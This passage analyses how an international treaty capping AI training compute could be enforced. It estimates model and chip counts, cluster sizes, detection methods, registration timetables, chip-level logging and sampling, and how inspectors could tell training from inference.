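### What the counts mean for a cap

A reporting law would require the regulator to oversee all these models and developers, whereas a cap would prohibit new runs above the line, and existing models above it would matter mainly because developers could build on them. The MIRI draft limits further training of existing models, so its inspectors would have had to track 50 to 100 models above 10^24 in mid-2025, including some that anyone can download and train further.

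The counts also indicate how many developers would apply to train below a cap. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. Most would fall below the 10^27 ban in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, so a licensing body under either proposal would handle a few dozen applications a year for released models.

The MIRI draft's monitored band starts much lower, at 10^22. Including unconfirmed models, Epoch AI's count above 10^23 rose from 167 in March 2024 to 324 in May 2025, or by about 135 a year, although some of the additions were probably older models that its researchers found late. Developers who now train above 10^24 would presumably apply to train just below it instead. Developers would also apply for runs between 10^22 and 10^23, and for runs they never publish. A few hundred applications a year therefore seems a reasonable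 minimum. That is perhaps ten times as many as under the two looser drafts, which set their bans a thousand times higher.

These figures exclude organisations that own enough chips to break the cap but have never trained a large model. Rahman and colleagues thought it worth finding out which organisations could train one, but left that outside their study. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule, covered computing clusters as well as models. A company that only rents out chips does not appear in counts of models, but inspectors enforcing a cap would need to know what its customers were running.

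## Counting and finding the clusters

A treaty designer has to count hardware rather than models to estimate how many places inspectors would have to search. This means finding out how many chips exist, who owns them, and how many buildings they are in.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. About 16 million of these were already running, assuming chips take three months to enter service after they are sold. The stock tripled during 2025. Shipments in the last quarter of that year were about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, according to supplier figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. If quarterly sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year since then, the total sold had passed 40 million by the end of September 2026. These totals leave out gaming cards,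 because Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies often called hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. The Chinese total was about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, according to a New York Times figure cited in chipbriefing's *Weekly*. xAI, smaller cloud companies and many other owners hold the remaining quarter or so. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware because they rent nearly all the chips they use.

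This concentration would help a treaty body, because the inventories of five companies would account for most of the world's chips. But public ownership data does not show where the chips are. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, American companies often build data centres abroad, and its separate database of large sites covers only a minority of the chips.

The largest known site in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American homes use, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They found that the speed of the leading machines had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. On that trend, the largest site would have had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and about 850,000 by the autumn of 2026.

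### How the chips are spread over sites

Pilz and colleagues also compiled the best public evidence on cluster sizes. They searched company announcements, news reports and existing lists of supercomputers, and recorded every single-campus system that, when it started up, was at least 1% as fast as the world's leading system at the time. Their analysis covers 470 systems with about 1.2 million chips in total.

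The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025, and its coverage is uneven. It includes 43% of Meta's chips, 10% of those in Amazon's cloud and none of Apple's. The minimum speed for inclusion also rose from about 40 H100s in 2019 to about 2,000 by March 2025, so the dataset contains almost nothing on recent clusters of the sizes that matter for a low cap. Epoch AI now marks the dataset as deprecated in *GPU Clusters* and refers users to a newer database of data centres.

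Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which they fitted to this data. In a Pareto distribution a few members are enormous and most are small, in a fixed pattern:

number of clusters larger than x = C × x^(−a)

C depends on how many chips there are in total, while a describes how quickly clusters become more common as their size falls. Cutting the size limit tenfold multiplies the number of clusters above it by 10^a. The number of chips behaves differently:

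chips in a tenfold size band ÷ chips in the band above it = 10^(a − 1)

If a is 1, each tenfold cut in the limit multiplies the number of sites by ten, and every band contains the same number of chips. If a is 0.7, each cut multiplies the number of sites by five, and each band has half as many chips as the one above. So a lower limit adds few chips only if a is well below 1.

The totals that Pilz and colleagues publish allow a rough estimate of a. If a were exactly 1, the second-largest cluster would be half the size of the largest, the third-largest a third the size, and so on. With Colossus as the largest, 470 clusters would add up to about 1.35 million H100-equivalents. The actual total is between 1.0 and 1.1 million, which corresponds to an a between 0.90 and 0.95.

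That is probably too high for today's chips, because many of the smaller systems in the dataset date from years when all systems were smaller. But some companies announce only their largest clusters, which biases the estimate in the other direction. The table therefore uses two values of a. It spreads the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 over clusters of 1 to 400,000 chips, and applies the two-year limits calculated earlier for each cap.

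| Training-compute cap | Unmonitored limit, in H100-equivalents | Sites above the limit (a = 0.7) | Share of chips at those sites (a = 0.7) | Sites above the limit (a = 0.9) | Share of chips at those sites (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 | 150 | 63% | 100 | 38% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 | 820 | 83% | 880 | 59% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 | 4,200 | 92% | 7,000 | 75% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 21,000 | 97% | 56,000 | 88% |

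Lowering the cap a thousandfold, from 10^27 to 10^24, multiplies the number of sites by 140 to 530 but the number of chips at those sites by only 1.5 to 2.3. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. A cap of 10^26 would involve a similar number of sites, and a cap of 10^24 at least thirty times as many.

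The bottom row is the least reliable, because it extends a pattern seen mostly in clusters of thousands of chips down to clusters of 16. The ownership figures suggest that the lower value of a is closer to the truth. If a were 0.9, clusters of 1,600 chips or fewer would hold 41% of the world's chips, but everyone except the five hyperscalers owns only 29%. The hyperscalers would need many small sites of their own to make up the difference. They may have some, which inspectors could find from the companies' inventories.

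The table stops at 10^24 because lower caps would mean limits of one or two chips or less, which would bring in gaming cards and workstations, and the stock figures exclude these.

### Which methods work at which size

Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways of finding clusters, once for a government searching its own territory and once for other countries checking that government's work. The table shows the cluster sizes at which they consider each method very useful. The ratings cover clusters of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 16 H100-equivalents, and single chips, for which they list no useful method.

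| Method | Very useful at home | Very useful to other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting by owners | 16 to 100,000 | 16 to 100,000 |
| Supply-chain records | 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 to 100,000 |
| Inspections | 100 to 100,000 | 100 to 100,000 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 to 100,000 | Only somewhat useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
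| Power monitoring | Only somewhat useful | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Whistleblowers | Only somewhat useful | 16 to 100,000 |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |
| Paying owners to hand over or store chips | 16 to 100 | Only somewhat useful |
| Sting operations | 16 to 100 | Not useful |
| Tracking through chip firmware | Only somewhat useful | Only somewhat useful |

Scher and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement and have not tested the methods on real clusters. Their reasons are easier to assess than the ratings.

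Large data centres are easy to find by satellite because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so 10,000 H100s need about 14 megawatts. A site of that size usually has a large footprint and its own substation, and it gives off enough heat to show up in thermal images. The biggest sites also need high-voltage transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite pictures. An owner could bury the lines, but the digging would be visible too.

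A cheater could also put the chips inside a building that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit all the smelters, since there are few of them. But 1,000 H100s need only about 1.4 megawatts, and plenty of ordinary factories use that much. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers and need about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as 18 American homes, so they would not stand out in satellite images or electricity companies' records.

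Sales records can help investigators find chips in a building of any size. Investigators would collect several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and their distributors, then compare the chips sold with those that owners declare. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips through ordinary channels at some point. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's top four or five customers have accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, so investigators could check the largest buyers quickly. The other half came from a much larger number of buyers.

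Chips for small clusters pass through more sellers. A chipmaker often delivers to a company that assembles servers and sells them on, sometimes through other dealers. The chipmaker's records may therefore not show who ended up with the chips or which building they are in. Scher and colleagues nevertheless rate sales records as very useful to other countries for clusters as small as 16 chips, but only somewhat useful to the home government for clusters below 1,000. This difference is hard to explain, since they also suggest that foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records.

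An inspector can easily recognise a data centre from its server racks and cooling equipment. Two servers in the back room of an office are also easy to recognise, but the inspector has to know which office to visit. Inspectors can therefore confirm a suspicion about a small cluster, but they need other information to suspect it in the first place.

That information will often have to come from people. A large data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers, any of whom might talk to an interviewer or report a breach. But one person can run the two servers needed to hold 16 chips, so the high rating for whistleblowers at that size looks too high, although the chips might be part of a larger project that more people know about.

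Sting operations and payments to owners become more useful as clusters get smaller, because they are aimed at smugglers, companies and individuals. They are not much help against a government that hides its own chips. Chipmakers could add location tracking to their firmware security updates, but an owner who wants to hide chips could decline to install them.

Scher and colleagues say that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16,000 chips under a cap of 10^27 is in the fairly easy range. The limit falls to 1,600 at 10^26, which is near the size they are unsure about, and to 160 at 10^25, which is close to where they think difficulty may begin.

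Independent evidence on how small a hidden data centre could be is indirect. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that small facilities would be the first to escape a search, but they also rely on reasoning rather than tests. The dataset of Pilz and colleagues is in effect a test of what outsiders can find from public sources. They identified a matching system for about half of the 25 largest training runs, but did not know the exact location of most of the systems in their data. Intelligence agencies would do better because they have satellites, informants and legal powers that researchers lack. But most of the companies in the researchers' search had no reason to hide, and the researchers still missed at least 80% of the world's capacity.

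### The registration timetable

Scher and colleagues propose registering the largest clusters first. The table shows the proposed registration deadline for each cluster size and the time a cluster of that size would need to complete a forbidden run, at the optimistic speed used earlier.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
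|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1 | Never | 32 years | 3,200 years |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run started on the day the treaty took effect. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish such a run in three hours, before inspectors could get set up. Scher and colleagues therefore expect governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 chips before the treaty takes effect, and to send staff to the major data centres on the first day.

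With a looser cap of 10^26, inspectors would have more than three months to register a site with 10,000 chips and two years to register one with 1,600, and they could ignore anything smaller. Lowering the cap to 10^24 adds thousands of sites and cuts the time to register each site already covered by a factor of 100.

The timetable conflicts with the draft treaty. Article V gives each country 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and submit a full register. The timetable, which is in an appendix, allows two years to find the clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A country that followed it could therefore breach the treaty for about twenty months.

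The two can be partly reconciled, because the appendix also expects owners to have reported all their clusters to their own governments by day 100. The remaining time would then go mainly to looking for clusters that owners had not reported. But a government cannot truthfully certify on day 120 that it has located every cluster if it expects to keep finding more for another year and a half. A treaty with a cap of 10^24 would need either a later deadline or a register that countries could correct without penalty.

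Scher and colleagues mention the alternative of staggering the treaty's own deadlines by cluster size, for instance 10 days for clusters above 100,000 chips and another 30 for those above 10,000. This would match the deadlines to what intelligence services can manage, but it would also give governments more time to hide small clusters. They compare it to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because those were hard to detect.

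### Moving small clusters into shared facilities

Nobody could station inspectors at 21,000 sites, so the draft would reduce the number of sites. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if their owners installed the necessary security and monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into a shared facility. They would still own the chips and would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could offer cheap electricity or buy the chips. In the United States, the government could also take the chips if it paid compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

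The rules for moving chips are strict because chips are easy to lose in transit. A country would have to give the treaty body at least 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for its approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working ones until the treaty body certified that they had been destroyed, since someone might repair them.

On the Pareto figures, clusters between 16 and 1,000 H100-equivalents would contain about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at 20,000 sites if a is 0.7, or 4.1 million at 54,000 sites if a is 0.9. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, housing these chips would take 3 to 6 gigawatts, roughly the power supply of ten to twenty data centres like Colossus. Some of that capacity already exists in large data centres, and newer chips need less power for the same speed, but the treaty body would probably have to wait for new buildings. Scher and colleagues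 accept that locating large data centres might take only days or weeks, while moving the chips could take longer.

Once the small clusters had been moved into shared facilities, there would be far fewer sites to inspect. If each shared facility held 10,000 H100-equivalents, the relocated chips would fill about 200 to 400 of them. Including the clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents that stayed in place, inspectors would have some 1,300 to 1,800 facilities to monitor under a cap of 10^24, only about twice as many as under a cap of 10^26. The steep rise in the number of sites is therefore mostly a one-off burden, lasting while inspectors find the small clusters and owners move them. Inspectors would still have to search for undeclared clusters, and the move would not make that search easier.

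Future chips might not need to be moved from their owners' buildings if they could securely report their own location and use. Scher and colleagues expect such features to take another two to five years to develop, followed by more time to produce or retrofit the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports a wider range of expert opinion, from two years to never.

### New chips and those already sold

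AI chip production depends on TSMC and very few other companies. TSMC probably has only two or three plants that run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to each AI chip, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from these factories through packaging, testing and sale until it was installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

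This supports an important objection to the idea that low caps are hard to enforce. The same factories make the same chips whatever the cap is. A treaty body that tracks every new chip to a declared site would know about a cluster of 16 chips as surely as one of 16,000. The cost of tracking would depend on how many chips the factories made and hardly at all on the cap.

For new AI chips the objection is largely right. Inspectors can tell them from phone chips by their high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. Inspectors have also monitored factory gates before. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, large vehicles leaving missile plants. The main gap is China's own supply chain, which outsiders know less about. Huawei supplied about 3% of the computing power in the shipments that Voronoi lists for the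 last quarter of 2025. If China joined the compute-cap treaty, its factories would be monitored in the same way.

But factory monitoring would begin only when the treaty did, and the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 have already left the factory. If the total stock continued to triple every year, chips made before monitoring began would make up a third of it after one year and a ninth after two. The number of chips a cheat needs does not grow with the stock, though, and the old chips would remain available until they wore out or became too inefficient to be worth running, typically after a few years.

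Records of existing chips must be much more accurate under a low cap than under a high one. The next table compares the number of H100s needed for a 100-day run with the stock sold by the end of 2025 and with 100,000 smuggled H100s, a figure at the low end of current estimates.

| Training-compute cap | H100s for a 100-day run | Share of the chips sold by end of 2025 | Simultaneous runs possible on 100,000 smuggled H100s |
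|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 117,000 | 0.6% | None |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11,700 | 0.06% | 8 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,170 | 0.006% | 85 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 117 | 0.0006% | About 850 |

With a cap of 10^27, inspectors who had accounted for 99.5% of the world's chips could be confident that nobody had enough of the missing ones to breach the cap quickly. At 10^24, they could account for 99.99% and still have 2,000 chips missing, enough for 17 quick breaches. Public estimates are far less accurate than that. Epoch AI's figure for Google's own chips has a margin of error of more than half a million H100-equivalents in either direction. Company records are surely much better, but at the lowest cap, thefts, clerical errors and undocumented resales would matter even if they affected only a few hundred chips.

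Smuggling shows how large the gaps in the records can be. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI cites a highly uncertain estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. Press reports describe further smuggling in 2025, worth several billion dollars, or at least tens of thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have been smuggled into China so far. The upper figure would nearly double the recorded computing power of Chinese companies.

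Whether smuggled chips could defeat a cap depends on how many chips someone would have to gather in one place. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than 100,000 chips, in a building that satellites would almost certainly find. A run of 10^26 would take about a tenth of the low estimate, still at a site large enough to see from above. A secret project at 10^25 would need only about 1% of the low estimate, and inspectors might or might not detect the building. A project at 10^24 would need 117 chips, which would fit into 15 servers and could come from a single smuggled shipment.

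Someone could also build an unmonitored cluster by collecting chips that people own legally within the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. The draft bars owners from moving these chips between sites to avoid monitoring, but it requires countries to make only reasonable efforts to monitor their sale and notice when someone collects them. Scher and colleagues chose not to require a register of every chip, partly because they expect few chips to be left once inspectors have catalogued the larger clusters. The Pareto figures suggest that many would be left, with 3 to 12% of the stock, or about 450,000 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, in clusters of 16 or fewer. The distribution is least reliable for clusters this small, but even a tenth of the lower figure would be enough for several hundred runs at 10^24.

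A treaty could close part of this gap by registering every AI chip and recording each sale, as many countries do with cars. That would cost little for chips not yet made. For existing chips, owners would have to come forward, and those who bought smuggled chips would have a strong reason not to.

The objection fails altogether for caps of 10^23 and below, where gaming cards come into scope. These cards use ordinary graphics memory, so monitoring the makers of high-bandwidth memory would miss them. Shops sell them to the public, with no declared facility as their destination.

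## How closely declared data centres must be watched

The owner of a declared data centre can still break the cap there. Lowering the cap makes this easier, because a forbidden training run can take up a smaller share of the site's computing. On a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, for example, a run that used every chip would take about 12 days at 10^26 FLOP but less than three hours at 10^24.

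A cheat would more likely set some of the chips aside for a month and let the rest serve customers. Inspectors could look for such a run by checking chips at random. If the site has N chips, the run uses k of them and inspectors check s:

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − k/N)^s

Each check has a 1 − k/N chance of missing the run, and the run goes undetected only if every check misses it. A 95% chance of detecting it requires about s = 3N/k checks when k is a small share of N.

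| Training-compute cap | Time for the whole site to reach it | Chips needed for a 30-day run | Share of the site | Chips to check for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 117 days | More than the site has | – | – |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | 38,600 | 39% | 7 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours | 3,860 | 3.9% | 77 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 386 | 0.39% | 775 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 17 minutes | 39 | 0.04% | About 7,400 |
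| 10^22 FLOP | Under 2 minutes | 4 | 0.004% | About 53,000 |

The last two rows assume that inspectors never check the same chip twice, which matters once they check a large share of the site's chips. Down to 10^23, each tenfold cut in the cap multiplies the number of checks by about ten. Inspectors would have to repeat the checks every month, so a cap of 10^24 would mean about 9,300 checks a year at this site.

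All this assumes that a chip still carries evidence of what it was doing weeks earlier, but chips normally keep none. Without it, inspectors would see only what was running when they arrived. A training run that used the whole site and reached a cap of 10^26 would last 39% of the month, so a single surprise visit would have a fair chance of catching it. With the cap at 10^24, the run would last only 0.4% of the month.

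### Logging and sampling chips

The sampling argument comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which also proposes a way for chips to keep the evidence. A chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy whatever part of a model was in its memory. In Shavit's worked example, this would happen about once every ten days. The firmware would then compute a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and store the hash where the owner could not alter it. The owner would keep the copy. The moments have to be random because the owner could otherwise swap in a harmless model just before each one.

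The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the code and settings, the data in the order they were used, and versions of the model saved during training. Inspectors who picked a chip would compare its serial number with a register, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The owner would then have to provide a transcript of the run that produced each logged copy. Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would rerun only a few stretches between saved versions, on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the results nearly matched. They could not demand an exact match, because small hardware differences make even identical runs diverge.

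Two details of the scheme raise the number of checks above the figures in the table. A month of logging at Shavit's rate would leave a copy on about 95% of the chips in a run, so inspectors would need about 5% more checks. A copy made early in a run proves little, since the owner can claim that training stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. To catch runs at the cap, inspectors would have to look for runs half the size of the cap, which could double the number of checks to as many as 1,550 a month at 10^24.

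Stretching the run over more months on fewer chips would hardly help a cheat, because inspectors get another chance to catch it every month. Shavit calculates that making the run a hundred times longer would lower the chance of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the run over several owners would help more, since each would contribute only a small share of its chips. Inspectors would then have to treat all declared chips as a single stock. With the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, they would have to check about 1,200 chips a month worldwide for a cap of 10^26 and about 124,000 for a cap of 10^24.

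An owner might also report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit proposes that every run start from random parameters produced by a known generator, so that inspectors can confirm there was no earlier training. Faked transcripts are a more serious problem. Researchers have already made some that pass earlier versions of the re-running test, and Shavit leaves open how to design a reliable one.

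Some chips also do work such as climate modelling, which leaves no AI model in memory to copy. Shavit accepts that some chips will have to be exempt from logging until inspectors can reliably tell such work from training. Exempting 1% of the chips at the example site would be harmless under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which those chips would need more than three years to reach. The same exemption would defeat a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because they would reach it in only 12 days.

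### From declarations to shutdown

Article VII of the MIRI draft lists many other ways to monitor a declared site and lets the treaty body choose among them. The table orders the main ones roughly by how intrusive they are for the owner. The caps in the last column are estimates for the 100,000-chip site, based on the arithmetic above, because nobody has tested these measures on a site of that size.

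| Measure | What it tells inspectors or prevents | What it costs the owner | Caps that call for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What the owner claims the chips did | Some paperwork | All |
| Power, heat and network readings | How hard the chips work and how much they communicate | Clues about how busy the site is | All, and nearly enough alone at 10^27 |
| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone has moved, opened or rewired machines | A view of the site's layout | All |
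| Resident inspectors | What is running at any moment | Foreign officials on site every day | 10^25 and below |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the declared code and data produced the model | Access to code, data and models | Spot checks at 10^26, routine from 10^25 down |
| On-chip mechanisms | What each chip computed | New or altered chips, and a risk of back doors | 10^24 and below |
| Bandwidth limits | Prevent large training runs | No large training, lawful or not | 10^24, until on-chip mechanisms are trustworthy |
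| Shutdown | Prevents all use | All use of the chips | 10^23 and below, or wherever the rest fails |

Meters let inspectors check whether the declared work adds up to what the site used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, calls this compute accounting. Its weakness is measurement error. To rule out a forbidden run lasting a month, inspectors would have to account for the site's work to within 39% at a cap of 10^26, but to within 0.4% at 10^24.

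Baker and colleagues restrict their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly because small violations are hard to tell from statistical noise. They add that monitoring only much larger uses, of hundreds of thousands of chips, may be more practical. Two thousand H100s perform about 10^25 operations in two months, so the MIRI cap of 10^24 is well below the range they studied.

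The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals for nuclear inspections worldwide, according to Scher and colleagues. In a data centre, they would show whether someone had added a cable or removed a server, but not what the chips were computing. Resident inspectors also have a precedent, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant. Resident inspectors become important at a cap of 10^25, because the whole site could then finish a forbidden run in little more than a day and a visiting team would probably arrive too late to stop it.

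With a cap of 10^24, hundreds of physical checks a month at one site would be slow and disruptive, and automatic records from every chip would be more practical. The workload would then depend on the number of chips and hardly at all on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten's view that monitoring declared hardware stays feasible at low thresholds is most plausible if inspectors use such records. But the records would have to be nearly perfect, because an owner who could falsify them on 386 of 100,000 chips could complete a forbidden run every month.

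On-chip mechanisms could also let someone switch chips off remotely. The MIRI draft would give this power to the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both detect breaches and punish them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use. If none of these methods lets the treaty body be sure what a site is doing, the MIRI draft requires the owner to turn the hardware off, and inspectors would keep confirming that it stayed off.

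### Telling training from running a model

Most declared chips would probably be running existing models, which the MIRI draft allows. Inspectors can often distinguish this from training by the network traffic. Machines training a model together exchange gigabytes of corrections after every step, whereas a machine serving a chatbot mainly sends out text, with only a few thousand bytes in a long answer. Slow cables between machines would therefore still allow them to run existing models but make a large training run impractical, at least with the training methods of 2025. The draft also lets the treaty body restrict the chips' speed, memory bandwidth and number formats.

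Slow cables only help if a single machine cannot complete a forbidden run. A server with eight H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only five months to reach 10^23 and 15 days to reach 10^22. Newer machines are much larger. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with fast internal connections, is about as fast as 180 H100s and could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two months. To prevent that, the treaty body would have to slow the connections inside the rack, but very large models also need those fast connections for inference.

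Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because it combines inference with training. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. While the model makes attempts, the chips do the same work as they would when running a chatbot. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, 20 out of every 26 operations look like inference.

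The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but its definitions do not specify whether the attempts count towards the total. If they do not, a developer in this example could use more than four times as much compute as the limit appears to allow. This matters most for the draft's limit of 10^23 on further training, because developers often use reinforcement learning to improve existing models.

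Reinforcement learning also undermines one of Shavit's defences against faked transcripts, in which the owner records a hash of the training data before the run begins. The model produces much of its own data during reinforcement learning, so the owner cannot hash that data in advance. Inspectors would instead have to check that each recorded attempt came from the model as it was at that stage of training.

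Monitoring is simpler at a site that is allowed to run only existing models. A model's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, while reinforcement learning keeps changing them. Inspectors could list the hashes of the permitted models and treat any other model found in a chip's memory as a sign of training.

### Duties in the monitored band

The MIRI draft lets developers train above 10^22 FLOP, up to the cap, but only under close supervision. Before a run starts, the developer must report it, estimate its total compute, and give the treaty body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. The staff can ask for any further documents and refuse the run if they do not get enough access to the data. They also agree in advance on small changes the developer may make during training, and the developer must report each change when making it.

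Inspectors representing the United States and China must then come to the training site and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on the treaty body's list of approved methods. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes, and the article sets no deadline for their decision. A company in France or Japan would therefore need the consent of the US and Chinese governments for a run that might cost only $10,000. Either government could also hold back a foreign competitor by delaying approval of its runs.

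Once training begins, the treaty body can monitor the run, ask for saved versions of the model, including the finished one, and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. A pause order would do little at a very large site, where a run of 10^24 FLOP takes less than three hours. The treaty body could solve this by limiting the number of chips in each approved run. With 1,000 H100s, for example, the same run would take 12 days.

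The treaty body could also make exceptions for activities such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology. It could let some of these training runs exceed the cap under supervision and routinely approve others.

These duties depend on where the monitored band starts rather than on the cap itself. A treaty with a cap of 10^24 could leave smaller runs unsupervised, so developers would not need approval for them and inspectors would have a few hundred fewer applications to review each year. But inspectors would know less about each lawful run and would find it harder to notice one that continued past the cap. On the example site, a run at half the cap would exceed it in about another 80 minutes.

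### What inspectors could learn

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal verification scheme as one that proves compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Developers most need to protect their models' parameters, since anyone who copies them has the model. Baker and colleagues would have owners declare parameters, code, training data and records of how people use the models, which could include private conversations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even a data centre's location and capacity can reveal something of strategic value.

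Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training site. They could still remember what they read, and a valuable training method may take only a page to describe. The list of approved techniques reduces this risk, because developers could not use a secret new method in a monitored run. The training data would then probably be the most sensitive material. But the treaty body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China, so developers would have to trust both governments as well as the inspectors.

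A lower cap would expose more lawful work to inspectors. Under Shavit's scheme, an owner must produce a transcript for every training run that an inspected chip took part in, however small, because inspectors cannot otherwise tell a small run from part of a large one. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would check about a hundred times as many chips as at 10^26, and most of the transcripts they examined would come from lawful work.

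Shavit's main proposed protection is a trusted cluster, a small group of chips with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The owner would first give inspectors only hashes of the code, data and saved models. Later the owner would load the originals into the cluster, which would confirm that they matched the hashes, re-run the chosen stretches of training and report only pass or fail. Both sides would have to guard the cluster or find a third party they trusted. They might also need a separate cluster for each type of chip, because different chips give slightly different results.

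Another option is Confidential Computing, a set of security features in recent AI chips. Two parties can supply encrypted data to a program that both have examined, and the chip runs the program and releases only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to test an AI model confidentially. The UN board warns that some states could probably break this protection, and Baker and colleagues expect that current versions can be hacked. Owners who do not want foreign inspectors in their buildings could instead remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

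Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest case. The MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at these sites, which would make the treaty easier for governments to accept. This arrangement would also give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do so, particularly under a cap of 10^24, when about a hundred chips would be enough to exceed it.

### Which tools are ready

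Researchers disagree about how soon technical monitoring could work between rival states. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) studied ways to verify several possible agreements. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to a summary by the think tank IAPS. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. The most optimistic experts the UN board cites think on-chip mechanisms would cost tens of millions of dollars to develop.

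Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. One relies on security features in the chips. Two rely on devices that inspectors attach from outside, one to intercept network traffic and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but expect that owners could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

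Network devices still need software that can confirm from the intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. For power meters, researchers need better estimates of how much power a given job should use. On-chip methods need hardware that rival governments can both inspect and trust, and owners may have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Devices attached from outside could be added to many existing chips, so they are more promising for the millions already in use.

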